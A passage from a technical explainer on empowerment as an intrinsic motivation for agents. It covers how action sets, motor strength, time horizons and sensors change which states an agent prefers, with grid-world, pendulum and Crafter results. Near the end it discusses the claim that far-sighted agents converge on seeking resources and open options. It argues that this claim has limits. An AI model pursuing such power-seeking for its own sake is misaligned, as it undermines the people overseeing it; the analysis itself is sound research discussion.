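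The tie also depends on reading the sensor after exactly n steps. If a sequence could be shorter, stopping early would have the same effect as waiting.

### Options and learned skills instead of single moves

The inputs to the channel don't have to be single moves. In reinforcement learning, an option is a policy together with a rule for when it ends, such as "go to the key and pick it up". Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, define the empowerment of a state s over n options as

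E(s) = max over p(o₁, …, oₙ) of I(O₁, …, Oₙ; S′, T′ | s)

where S′ is the state in which the last option ends and T′ is the time at which it ends. The structure is the same as in the original definition. The inputs are now sequences of options, and each may take many steps.

One experiment compares single moves with multi-step options in a grid world with a locked door, calculating for every cell how much empowerment the agent would gain from having the key. With three single moves, the key makes a difference only near the door, because from further away the agent could not get through the door in three steps. With three options, the key raises empowerment across the whole map, so an agent that follows this score has a reason to fetch the key from anywhere.

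Part of this difference comes from the horizon. Three options can take the agent much farther than three single moves, so the comparison changes both the action list and the horizon. A fairer test would give the single moves as many steps as the options take. But the number of move sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and avoiding a calculation over all of them is one reason to use options.

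Without the key, the agent in this example can perform only one task. Because it has no choice between tasks, its option empowerment is 0 bits everywhere, the same as for an agent killed by lava, even though it can still walk around freely. Ringstrom and Schrater generate the options from a function that records which actions change some other part of the world and where they do so, such as drinking at a lake. Anything this function leaves out cannot contribute to the agent's empowerment.

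Agents can also learn their own inputs. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, point out that papers disagree about whether the input is the next action, a sequence of actions, or the choice of a policy that reacts to what the agent senses. They use the choice of policy, and call each policy a skill. Their method trains two parts together. One learns a collection of skills that lead to distinguishable futures, which gives a lower bound on each state's empowerment. The other learns to move to states where that estimate is high. During training, the agent first moves to a promising state and then tries a skill from there.

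With this method, the effective list of actions depends on what the agent has already learned. A state that offers many possibilities to the agent's body can still get a low score, because the agent has no skills that use them. In one test, Ji and colleagues trained the two parts separately. The agent still learned useful skills from its starting position, but a simulated four-legged "ant" no longer made its way to the centre of its arena, and a simulated gripper did not reliably reach the blocks it could have moved. With joint training, the ant made its way to the centre and the gripper reliably reached the blocks. The gripper moved in behind them and stayed there, and its skills then knocked them in different directions.

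The largest test used a version of Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, in which the agent can collect materials, make tools and fight. The score counted only the agent's influence over its inventory. After a billion steps of training, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of exploring without rewards. It gathered wood and saplings, made tools at a crafting table, and fought or dodged zombies. Early in training, it also learned to build a house of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. An agent that received a reward for each step it survived learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

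This extends the earlier findings about building and survival to a much larger world, where nobody gave the agent an exact model. The house-building examples come from individual training runs. All the Crafter agents had the same 17 actions, so the experiment does not show which behaviours would disappear if, for instance, the agent could not place objects.

### Using empowerment to design a body

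If some bodies give more empowerment than others, a designer could search for a good body before deciding what it is for. Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution*, did this in simulation, using a score closely related to empowerment. They started with random bodies made of limbs and joints. In each generation they slightly changed the best bodies, had each new body make random movements, and trained a classifier to identify those movements from the final state. A body scored well if it had many possible movements and the classifier could tell them apart. The score is the mutual information between movements and final state when all movements are equally likely, whereas empowerment uses the movement probabilities that maximise this information.

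Each joint of a walking body could follow only one of four wave-like patterns, and each joint of a robot arm could apply only one of four constant forces. Four choices are worth 2 bits per joint, so adding joints raises a body's maximum score. Hejna and colleagues had to add a correction that reduces the benefit of extra joints, because without it evolution produced many-jointed bodies that were hard to control.

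Hejna and colleagues then trained the winning bodies on actual tasks. In two-dimensional locomotion, these bodies scored about 700 on average, compared with 330 for random bodies, 649 for bodies evolved with access to the task rewards, and 847 for a body designed by people. Bodies selected only for how widely their final states varied scored 360, so it mattered that the movements had distinguishable effects.

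The choice of movements also affected which bodies evolved. Hejna and colleagues swapped the two lists, giving constant forces to the walkers and wave patterns to the arms. The score fell from 700 to 610 in two-dimensional locomotion. For arms that had to push boxes, it fell from −295 to −432, close to the −449 of random bodies. Wave patterns hardly move an arm, so they reveal little about what the arm could do. In another test, all of a body's joints had to make the same movement at once, and the evolved bodies were not much better than random ones. A designer who uses such a score to choose a body still has to choose the actions first.

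A body can also change while the agent is using it. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an embodied agent's sensors and actuators are part of its environment, so the agent may have lost or gained a limb in some states of the world. If its world model includes these states, losing a limb usually lowers empowerment for the same reason that death does, which gives the agent a reason to protect its body. They propose a framework for studying this but do not test it.

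There is less evidence from physical robots. Salge and colleagues mention an early system that combined empowerment with conventional path planning to help a robot follow someone. Recent work on four-legged robots focuses on learning skills. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes the usual objective as the mutual information between a skill and some aspect of the movement it produces, which corresponds to effective rather than potential empowerment. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) reports a robot that learned a varied set of movements directly in the real world, using a related method that rewards variety and quality instead of empowerment. When its body was damaged, the robot could select movements from this set that still worked. The method outperformed the comparison methods in three of five damage tests on the physical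 robot and in five of nine in simulation.

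## What happens when the same actuators become stronger?

Stronger motors can also change a robot's preferences, even if its joints, sensors and list of commands stay the same. The nearest equivalent in the two-room world was the longer stride, which switched the agent from the workshop to the corridor at horizons of four to six steps. With continuous actions, strength is a separate setting. Researchers have studied it mostly on a pendulum, a rod that swings round a motorised pivot. The rod hangs down without help, but it stays upright only if the motor keeps correcting it.

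### Balancing with weak motors

Jung and colleagues simulated a rod 1 metre long, weighing 1 kilogram, with a motor that could exert at most 5 newton-metres. That is enough to hold the rod only about 31 degrees from the bottom, so the motor cannot lift it straight to the top. The agent chose among five torques, held each one for 0.2 seconds, and computed empowerment from all 125 sequences of three torques. Under the greedy rule, it swung the rod back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the top, then balanced it there for the rest of a 20-second run. Jung and colleagues also calculated the best controller for an agent whose explicit goal is to get the rod upright quickly, and it behaved almost identically to the empowerment-maximising agent.

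Empowerment is highest in the upright position because gravity amplifies small pushes there. Slight pushes to the left and right lead to very different angles and speeds half a second later, whereas at the bottom gravity pulls the rod back. In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) write that a low-energy controller can produce a richer set of distinct futures from the top.

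In a second test, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves while controlling it. The pendulum reached the top after about 250 steps. A standard learning algorithm rewarded for balancing needed more than ten times as long, although it eventually scored somewhat better on that reward.

Jung and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a bicycle moving at constant speed. The agent could shift the rider's weight by 2 centimetres, turn the handlebar with a small torque, or do nothing. Leaning more than 12 degrees counted as a fall and left the agent with zero empowerment, as death did in the block world. The agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans and roll speeds. In many of the failures, no controller could have prevented the fall.

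Their hardest case was the acrobot, a gymnast-like chain of two links that hangs from a bar and has a motor only at the hips. The agent found its own way to swing the acrobot up into a handstand, but the two torques on its action list, full strength in either direction, were not enough to balance it there. Jung and colleagues therefore added a third action, a conventional balancing controller they had designed for the handstand, which works only close to that position. With this action available, the agent kept the acrobot upright.

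In a later experiment without such an action, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, let the agent apply any torque up to a small maximum at the middle joint of a similar double pendulum. The agent balanced both links upright. With a single pendulum, a torque limit of 1 newton-metre and a horizon of half a second, the agent applied full torque for about 13 seconds to swing the pendulum to the top, then needed only tiny corrections to keep it there. They studied only weak agents because an agent with unlimited strength can force a controllable system into any state.

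Even with limited torque, balancing is less reliable than these runs suggest. Chung and colleagues used empowerment to score planned trajectories and measured how much of the time the pendulum spent within about 6 degrees of upright. A single pendulum spent 23 to 59 per cent of the time there, depending on the method used to search for the best plan, and a double pendulum never more than 3 per cent. Adding a reward for being upright raised the single pendulum's figure to between 78 and 100 per cent, although that reward alone never brought the pendulum upright.

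### Turning pushes into channels

Computing a full empowerment map by sampling sequences of torques can take days. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, reduced this to less than a second by approximating the effect of the actions near each state as

S = T A + Z

Here A is the list of pushes, S is the resulting angle and speed, and Z is Gaussian (bell-shaped) random noise. T is a table of each push's effect on the final angle and speed. The approximation is linear, so doubling a push doubles its effect. T depends on the state because gravity acts differently on a hanging rod than on an upright one.

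If the agent could push as hard as it liked, it could always make the effects stand out from the noise, and its empowerment would be infinite. Salge and colleagues therefore require the sum of the squared pushes in a sequence to be, on average, no more than a number P. They call P power, as communication engineers do, but it is not power in watts. Doubling the size of every push multiplies P by four.

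A standard operation on T, the singular value decomposition, sorts the possible pushes into independent channels. Each channel is a pattern of pushes, such as left early and right late, that moves the outcome in a direction of its own. The pendulum's outcome consists of two numbers, an angle and a speed, so it has at most two channels however many pushes the sequence contains. Each channel has a gain, which is the factor by which it multiplies the power put into it, relative to the noise. Empowerment is then

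E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ Pᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P

where gᵢ is the gain of channel i and Pᵢ is its share of the power.

The multiplier in this formula has to be the square of a singular value of T, although the 2012 and 2023 papers call it the singular value. The square is needed because a singular value is the factor by which a channel multiplies the size of a push, and power is size squared. The 2017 paper uses the controllability Gramian, a matrix that already contains the squares.

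The best way to share the power is called water-filling. Each channel is like a vessel whose floor stands at a height of 1/g, where g is its gain, so the channel with the highest gain has the lowest floor. If the vessels are connected, P units of water settle at one level, and the depth in each vessel is the power that its channel should get. With two channels, the stronger one gets all the power until P reaches 1/g₂ − 1/g₁, and the two share any further power equally.

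### How more power reverses a preference

Suppose state X has one channel with a gain of 8, and state Y has two channels with a gain of 3 each. In X, the agent puts all its power, P, into the single channel. In Y, it puts P/2 into each channel.

| P | Empowerment of X: ½ log₂(1 + 8P) | Empowerment of Y: log₂(1 + 1.5P) | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 1.32 bits | X |
| 2.22 | 2.12 bits | 2.12 bits | tie |
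| 4 | 2.52 bits | 2.81 bits | Y |

Both states gain from the extra power, but Y gains more because it has two channels. Each doubling of the power P adds at most half a bit to a single channel, so two channels can add up to a full bit.

When two states have two channels each, the state with the larger top gain therefore has more empowerment at very low power, and the state with the larger product of gains has more at very high power. If these are different states, their order reverses at some value of P. If the same state has both the larger top gain and the larger product, it has more empowerment at every value of P. The rule also covers X, whose missing channel counts as a gain of zero.

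Doubling P raises a pendulum state's empowerment by at most 1 bit and never lowers it, so it cannot reverse the ranking of two states whose empowerment differs by more than 1 bit.

### The pendulum that stays at the bottom

Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum whose rod started at the bottom. The simulation ran at 100 steps per second. At each step, the controller considered a range of evenly spaced pushes and calculated where each would take the rod if it lasted half a second. It computed the empowerment of each resulting state from four further virtual pushes, then applied the most promising initial push for a hundredth of a second and repeated the process.

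The tests covered motor power P from 0.1 to 1.5 and virtual pushes lasting from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds each. In some runs the pendulum swung up and came to rest at the top, in others it kept swinging, and in the rest it stayed at the bottom. At every power, the pendulum reached the top with at least one push duration, so the motor was always strong enough. When pendulums with the same power behaved differently, it was because of their empowerment maps rather than their mechanics.

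The maps also cover P = 5. For virtual pushes of 0.7 seconds, they show little empowerment at the bottom when P is low. As P increases, a ridge of high empowerment appears around the bottom, and the pendulum then stays there.

Salge and colleagues give their four-push table for a rod of any length. For a 1-metre rod and 0.7-second pushes, the gains are about 150 and 0.27 when the rod is upright, and 97 and 1.6 when it is hanging. The upright position has the larger top gain, but the hanging position has the larger product of the two gains, 155 against 41.

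| P | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 bits | 1.71 bits |
| 1 | 3.62 bits | 3.35 bits |
| 5 | 4.79 bits | 5.13 bits |

The order changes at a P of about 2.4. If the multipliers were singular values instead of their squares, it would change at about 1.9.

In their survey, Salge and colleagues suggest an intuitive reading in which an agent with weak actuators has to seek out a delicate position where small pushes have large effects, while an agent with a strong motor can stay at the bottom because it can reach everything relevant from there by force. The 2012 paper notes that the reversal happens at roughly the point where the motor no longer needs to swing the rod up, and suggests that the map reflects a real change in the system.

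A reason to doubt this is that, for the 1-metre rod, the order changes while the motor is still weak. At a P of 2.4, even a push using all the power at once would typically have less than a sixth of the strength needed to hold the rod horizontal.

A more serious problem is that the table assumes the angle and speed change at a constant rate during each virtual push. A 1-metre pendulum takes 2 seconds to swing back and forth, so a push of 0.7 seconds covers about a third of a swing. In this model, any small swing of an untouched hanging rod becomes about 2.4 times as wide with every step, whereas a real pendulum never swings wider by itself. This error inflates both gains of the hanging position.

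The equations for small swings can be solved exactly, and with the exact solution the order no longer reverses. The hanging position's gains fall from 97 and 1.6 to about 0.55 and 0.07. The upright position then has both the larger top gain and the larger product, for a rod of any length and pushes of any duration. Its top gain is larger because gravity adds to the effect of every push instead of undoing it. The product depends on how differently two pushes at different times affect the outcome. For two brief pushes separated by a time t, this difference is proportional to sinh(ωt) for the upright position and sin(ωt) for the hanging one, where ω² is gravity divided by the rod's length, and sinh(ωt) is always larger. By the rule above, the upright position therefore has more empowerment at every value of P. In the published four-push table, by contrast, the hanging position always has the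 larger product, so the order reverses at some power for any length and duration.

The exact solution holds only for small swings, so it does not settle what a strongly driven pendulum would prefer. In the linear model, a rod that falls from the top keeps accelerating for ever, whereas a real one swings round. Salge and colleagues warn that their approximation gets worse as the power or the duration increases, although they add that an agent with much more power may really have a different empowerment map. The usual approximation measures effects around doing nothing, and Chung and colleagues consider it reasonable only for small actions. The two-state example proves that more power can reverse a preference, but the pendulum result is weaker evidence that this happens in a physical system.

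### Average power and a hard maximum

All of these values assume a limit on average power, but a motor also has a maximum torque. Under an average limit, the distribution that achieves the capacity is Gaussian. About 5 per cent of its pushes are more than twice the typical size, and their size has no upper limit. The 2012 controller never pushes harder than a fixed maximum, but it scores states as if the agent could occasionally push much harder.

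Salge and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their survey. They chose the average limit because it makes the calculation tractable, but consider a fixed interval more natural for a robot, such as an arm whose acceleration must lie between −4 and +10 metres per second squared. They knew of no direct way to compute the capacity under such limits for several inputs and outputs with correlated noise. The 2017 paper mentions only in a footnote that a maximum at each moment could replace its limit on the total.

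An average limit is sometimes realistic. The heat produced in an electric motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so a limit on the mean squared torque is a reasonable model of a motor that must not overheat, but a poor one if the motor has a fixed maximum torque.

For a single channel, if no push can exceed M, the average squared push cannot exceed M², so the formula with P = M² gives an upper bound. This bound is nearly exact for a weak motor and about 1 bit too high for a strong one.

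With several channels, the type of power limit can change which of two states has higher empowerment. Suppose a robot has two motors. In one state, only the first motor has any effect, with a gain of 8. In the other, each motor drives its own channel with a gain of 5. When the motors are very weak, empowerment is proportional to gain times power. If the motors share a limit on average power, the agent does best to put all its power into the channel with the highest gain, so the first state has higher empowerment, by a ratio of 8 to 5. If each motor instead has its own hard maximum, using one does not reduce the power available to the other. The gains in the second state then add up to 10, so its empowerment is higher than the first state's.

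The pendulum has one motor, and its channels are patterns of pushes over time, so hard limits do not separate as neatly. A finite list of torques, like the one Jung and colleagues used, avoids this problem because the list itself contains the maximum. But three choices among five torques can never give more than log₂ 125 = 6.97 bits, however strong the motor is. Jung and colleagues warn that empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere if the outcomes lie far apart compared with the noise. Making the motor stronger while leaving the noise unchanged can push the outcomes that far apart, which leaves the empowerment map almost flat.

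## How does the time horizon change which states are preferred?

A longer horizon, like a stronger motor, lets an agent bring about more outcomes. In the two-room world, this changed the agent's preference from the workshop at 6 steps to the corridor at 8. In a larger world, the horizon also determines how much of the surroundings can affect a state's score.

### One maze at four horizons

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment across one maze at four horizons. The maze is a square of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. The sensor gives the agent's position and nothing happens at random, so a cell's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells where the agent can end up after that many steps. The table converts the published ranges from bits to numbers of cells and adds the figure for open ground.

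| Horizon | Range of empowerment | Reachable from the worst cell | Reachable from the best cell | Reachable on open ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 to 2.32 bits | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 to 3.70 bits | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 11 | 46 | 61 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 to 6.41 bits | about 23 | 85 | 221 |

At one step, a cell's empowerment depends only on its own walls. A dead end scores 1 bit, because the agent can either stay or leave through the one opening, and a cell without walls scores 2.32 bits. The agent therefore prefers crossings, even if most of their arms lead to dead ends. At two steps, the best cell still scores as high as open ground, so walls do not yet lower its score. At ten steps, a cell's own walls matter much less than its place in the maze. Its score depends on how much of the maze the agent can reach in ten steps, and cells with a short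 average distance to the rest of the maze tend to score high.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated these maps cell by cell and did not run an agent on them. A greedy agent could easily get stuck on the one-step map. In a long corridor without side openings, every cell scores log₂ 3, so an agent in the middle has no reason to walk in either direction. On the ten-step map, neighbouring cells in the same corridor often have different scores, so the agent can move towards higher ones, although the cell where it stops may not be the best in the maze.

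### Too short and too long

In the same paper, an agent can push a single box on an open grid, and its sensor gives the positions of both. With a horizon of five steps, cells near the box score up to 7.79 bits, which corresponds to 221 reachable combinations of the two positions. Every cell more than five steps from the box scores log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits, the same as if there were no box. Because the greedy rule scores the state after the next action, the box can influence the agent's choice from one step beyond the horizon, but an agent seven steps away still has no reason to approach it. Likewise, a doorway adds to a cell's score only if the agent can pass through it within the horizon.

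In their survey, Salge and colleagues describe the opposite failure, which they call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent can reach any of the maze's 100 cells from any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

A straight corridor of 101 cells, where the agent can step either way or wait, illustrates the change from one failure to the other. An agent that starts x steps from the left end can reach, within n steps, min(x, n) cells to its left, min(100 − x, n) cells to its right, and its own cell.

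| Horizon | Highest score | Cells that share it | Score at either end | Where a greedy agent from one end stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 99 | 1.00 bits | 1 cell in |
| 10 | 4.39 bits | 81 | 3.46 bits | 10 cells in |
| 50 | 6.66 bits | 1 | 5.67 bits | 50 cells in |
| 75 | 6.66 bits | 51 | 6.25 bits | 25 cells in |
| 100 | 6.66 bits | 101 | 6.66 bits | does not move |

With a short horizon, the agent moves away from the end wall only until it can no longer reach the wall within the horizon. With a long one, it stops as soon as it can reach both ends within the horizon. Only a horizon of 50 steps makes the agent prefer the middle cell to all others, and a designer can't know that number without knowing how long the corridor is. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv make the same point about games new to the agent in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*. They add that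 a single fixed horizon is unlikely to suit a world where different parts require looking ahead by different amounts.

A very detailed sensor can give every cell the same empowerment at any horizon. Salge and colleagues consider a sensor that records every action the agent takes. Each action sequence then produces a different reading, so each cell's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences. With five actions and ten steps, that is log₂ 9,765,625 ≈ 23.2 bits, whether the cell is a dead end or a crossing.

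However, a long horizon equalises empowerment only among states that the agent can move between in both directions. Suppose that the world is finite and deterministic, the agent can always wait, and the sensor gives the full state. At a long enough horizon, a state's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can ever reach from it. If the agent can go from s to t and back, it can reach exactly the same states from both, so their empowerment is equal. If it can go from s to t but not back, it can reach everything from s that it could reach from t, and also s itself, so t has strictly lower empowerment.

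In such a world, a greedy agent with a very long horizon never takes an irreversible step, because waiting always scores higher. It has no preference among reversible steps. Christov-Moore and colleagues call a world non-ergodic if an agent's past can permanently prevent it from reaching some regions, and they treat death as the extreme case. The agent would therefore still avoid the lava in the block world at any horizon long enough to make empowerment equal across the rest of the map.

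### A door in a wall

Ji and colleagues replace the fixed number of steps with a random one, whose distribution depends on the discount factor g. With g = 0.5, half of the readings show the starting state before the agent has had any effect, a quarter come after one step, and an eighth come after two. With g = 0.95, only 5 per cent of the readings show the starting state, and more than a third come after 20 or more steps.

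They computed maps for two grids of 8 by 8 cells, each divided by a wall with one opening. These are the regions with the highest empowerment:

| Position of the opening | g = 0.5 | g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | the opening | the opening |
| Corner | the centres of the two halves | the opening |

The ranking reverses only in the second grid, where the opening is in the corner. At a short horizon, the centre of either half ranks above the opening, because the opening has few cells nearby. At a long horizon, the opening ranks higher, because an agent there can quickly go deep into either half, while an agent in the centre of one half must take a detour to reach the other. A central opening has many cells nearby and quick access to both halves, so it ranks highest at both discount factors.

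Ji and colleagues prove a formula that helps to explain why openings score well. In their formula, an agent tries repeatedly to reach a particular outcome from the same starting state, either picking a skill at random for each attempt or committing to one skill. Committing reduces the expected number of attempts by some factor, and empowerment is the logarithm of that factor, averaged over skills and the outcomes they lead to. If each of four skills always leads to its own outcome, a random choice needs four attempts on average and the right skill needs one, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At an opening between two rooms, committing to "left" or "right" saves many attempts.

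The published values are lower bounds, because Ji and colleagues searched only a random sample of the possible policies, which are too numerous to list. The door experiment also produced only maps, but on smaller grids they trained an agent to maximise the discounted sum of future empowerment instead of following the greedy rule. In one grid, with g = 0.99, the agent went up a hallway to fetch a key that opened the rest of the grid, then took the key to the centre.

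An agent of this kind has two horizons, each set by its own discount factor. One determines how much of the future each state's score covers, and the other determines how far ahead the agent plans when it adds up the scores. Ji and colleagues used the same value for both in these experiments, but a designer could set them separately.

### Three times that "horizon" combines

Within a single score, "horizon" can refer to how long the agent acts, how long the gap is before the sensor reading starts, or how long the reading lasts. In ordinary n-step empowerment, the agent acts for the whole period and the sensor is read once, immediately afterwards. Tiomkin and colleagues define a generalised empowerment in which all three durations can vary, and show that it includes measures closely related to two others.

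- If the agent acts for one step and the sensor reads a single state after a very long gap, the result is a controlled Lyapunov exponent. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two almost identical starting states drift apart. The controlled version counts only the differences that the agent's action can create.
- If the agent acts for one step and the sensor reads the whole path that follows, the result is a version of causal entropic forcing, a proposal by Wissner-Gross and Freer to steer a system towards states with the most varied future paths. The original also counts variety that arises by chance. The version by Tiomkin and colleagues, which they call "kicked", counts only the variety that the agent's first action causes.

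These choices can reverse a preference even if nothing else changes. Suppose an agent has a sensor that registers sound and colour, and it can go to a bell or a flower bed. At the bell, it can ring or keep quiet, and the sound is gone by the next reading. At the flower bed, it can plant a red or a white tulip. The bed has room for one bulb, and the flower opens just in time for the fifth reading.

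| The agent acts | The sensor reads | Bell | Flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | straight after the action | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| once | at step 5 only | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| once | at every step up to 5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| five times | at step 5 only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| five times | at every step up to 5 | 5 bits | 1 bit |

The fourth row is ordinary five-step empowerment, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either place. A gap before the reading favours lasting or delayed effects, and a long reading favours effects the agent can produce repeatedly.

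On the pendulum, by contrast, the three measures agree. With the same half-second horizon, all three produce similar maps and lead the agent to balance the rod. The controlled Lyapunov exponent and the kicked version bring it upright after about 10 seconds, and ordinary empowerment after 13. This agreement is expected because gravity amplifies an early push near the top, so the push affects the final state as well as the path. The agreement is only weak evidence of how the measures compare in worlds where some effects fade and others arrive late.

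Tiomkin and colleagues also tested the length of the time step. They kept the horizon at half a second, repeatedly made the steps four times shorter, and found that the highest empowerment value on the map converged. In their version, the horizon in seconds therefore affects empowerment itself, while the number of steps affects only the accuracy of the calculation. This holds because they limit the total power of the pushes. If the agent instead chooses from a list of actions, halving the step lets it choose twice as often in the same time, which alone may raise its empowerment.

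### Attempts to soften the choice

One reason for using short horizons is that long ones require too much computation. An agent with four moves has about a billion possible sequences of 15 steps. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv reached this horizon in stages. Their agent examined all five-step sequences and kept 16 of them. It then extended each of these by every possible five-step sequence, again kept 16, and repeated the extension and selection once more. In total, it examined 33,792 sequences.

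To decide which sequences to keep, they grouped them using the information bottleneck, a method that compresses a list while preserving its information about something else, here the final state. They then kept one sequence from each group. The sequences they kept tended to end in cells that no other sequence reaches, such as the cell at the end of a straight walk north. An agent can reach most other cells by several routes, so each of those routes contributes less to its empowerment.

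This method lets the agent look further ahead, but it no longer ranks states. Anthony and colleagues state that they stopped using empowerment to measure how desirable a state is and used it only to filter action sequences. In their later work on games, they kept one sequence for every state the agent can reach. In a deterministic world this loses no empowerment, and the amount of computation usually grows with the number of states instead of the number of sequences. This makes a map of empowerment easier to compute, but the map can still be flat.

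The soft-horizon method splits the horizon into two parts. The agent selects n-step action sequences but judges them by what could happen over a further m steps. It groups sequences whose possible futures overlap and treats each group as a strategy. From each group, it picks the sequence that contributes most to its empowerment over all n + m steps.

Anthony and colleagues tested this in a world based on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. One box blocked the doorway to a second room. The agent had no goal and could keep 2 of the 256 possible four-step sequences. With m = 3, it moved the box in every result, either to one side of the doorway or into it. With m = 5, it stood below the box without having moved it in 93 per cent of the results. From there it could still push the box to either side, which left 38 outcomes open, or 5.25 bits. Clearing the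 doorway immediately left 31, or 4.95 bits.

Two extra steps in the second horizon therefore changed the agent's usual choice from moving the box to leaving it in place. With the soft horizon, the choice still depended on horizon length, but now through the second horizon. Results from a larger puzzle with three trapped boxes also suggest that the horizon affects what the agent does. With n = 14 and m = 5, the agent retrieved two of the boxes as far as possible in 81 and 69 per cent of runs respectively, but the third in only 43 per cent. The third was the only box it could not bring all the way through the doorway in 14 steps.

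In a second game, based on Pac-Man, three ghosts hunted the player through a maze, and the player's score was the number of steps it survived. Without a second horizon (m = 0), a longer first horizon did not improve the score. With m of 1 or more, the player survived longer, and its survival time generally increased with m. Anthony and colleagues explain that with m = 0, the player rates a sequence that ends in death as highly as one that ends in a position with many options.

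They equate m = 0 with standard empowerment, but most other experiments use a different, greedy rule. Their player selects whole action sequences by how much each contributes to its present empowerment. The greedy rule chooses a single action and takes into account what the agent could do afterwards. This is closer to n = 1 with a positive m, so the Pac-Man result does not show that a greedy player would fail to avoid the ghosts.

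Another approach is to use many horizons at once. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, add up the empowerment values for every horizon and give longer ones less weight:

E(s) = E₁(s) + λ E₂(s) + λ² E₃(s) + …

Here Eₙ is n-step empowerment and λ is a number between 0 and 1. In their grid world, the empowerment map is mostly flat at 32 steps, which is the problem they wanted to avoid. They trained agents to seek high empowerment and then measured how quickly these agents learned to reach particular goals. With a simple learning algorithm, the agents needed less data than agents trained from scratch, but the benefit shrank when the horizon was too short or too long. With the weighted sum, performance was as good or better and hardly depended on λ.

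Schneider and colleagues saw no clear benefit with PPO, a more advanced algorithm. With DQN, another widely used algorithm, the agents learned faster and performed somewhat better by the end of training.

The sum works well in such a world because a horizon at which all states score the same adds the same amount to each, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In the corridor of 101 cells, the middle cell has the highest score at every horizon, sometimes tied with others. Any weighted sum that includes the 50-step horizon therefore ranks the middle cell first, whatever the weights.

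When different horizons favour different states, the agent's preference depends on how its designer weights them. In the two-room world, the agent prefers the workshop with λ = 0.8, but with λ = 0.95 it prefers the corridor once the sum includes horizons of up to 18 steps. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect short-term and long-term empowerment to generally lead to different actions, and they describe lasting survival as a problem of "multiscale empowerment maximization".

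The weighted sum and the random reading time that Ji and colleagues use both involve a discount factor, but the sum allows a separate best plan for each horizon. With a random reading time, the agent must use a single skill for all horizons, and the sensor does not register how much time has passed. In a deterministic world with the same weights, the random reading time can therefore never give a higher value than the sum.

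### Do very long horizons make agents alike?

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) all we need* argues that agents with very different final goals behave more alike the further ahead they plan, because resources, safety and open options are useful for almost any distant goal. This might suggest that the choice of horizon stops mattering once the horizon is long enough. Ji and colleagues cite a related result by Turner and co-authors, who prove that under certain symmetry assumptions about the world and the uncertain reward, optimal agents prefer actions that leave many options open.

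The flat map is a problem for this argument. If patient agents all came to seek empowerment, a long-horizon empowerment map should show where they would go, but in the maze it gives every cell the same rank. Patient agents with different goals also behave differently there. In the corridor, two agents with goals at opposite ends each walk straight to their own goal, because neither gains anything by stopping in the middle.

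A short proof shows how far this problem extends. Suppose that the agent can reliably get from state s to state t in d steps. From s, it can spend d steps on the way to t and use the remaining n − d steps there, so

Eₙ(s) ≥ Eₙ₋d(t)

where the horizon on the right is n − d steps. The lead that t has over s at horizon n therefore cannot exceed the amount that t's own empowerment gains when its horizon grows from n − d steps to n.

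In most grid worlds, the empowerment an agent gains by moving to a better cell shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, even if the world is infinite. In a corridor that is closed at one end and endless in the other direction, the cell ten steps from the closed end has 0.93 bits more empowerment than the end cell at a horizon of 10, but only 0.014 bits more at a horizon of 1,000. An agent that estimates empowerment from random action sequences, as the block-world agents did, could easily miss such a small difference.

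A head start keeps its value only if each step multiplies the number of possible outcomes rather than adding to it. If the number doubles with every step, a head start of ten steps can be worth 10 bits at any horizon. An economy in which resources buy more resources might work this way while it grows. Cannell's argument is most convincing for such worlds and for worlds with irreversible losses, where an agent has a reason to avoid dead ends even at a very long horizon.

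Even if preferences converged as the horizon grew, agents that differ in their other settings would still prefer different states. In the two-room world, for example, an agent that senses only the lamp and one that senses only its location favour different rooms at every horizon.

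## How does the choice of sensor decide what the agent tries to control?

Empowerment counts an effect only if the agent's sensor registers it, so the choice of sensor determines which effects count. The 2005 box experiment shows this clearly because it varies the sensor and the world's physics separately.

### A box that the agent can see, push, both or neither

Klyubin and colleagues placed a single box on an unbounded grid and calculated five-step empowerment for the cells around it. The agent could move in four directions or wait. They compared four cases, combining two kinds of box with two kinds of sensor. The box either stayed fixed and blocked the agent or moved when the agent walked into it. The sensor gave either the agent's position alone or the positions of both the agent and the box.

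| Sensor | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Both positions | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

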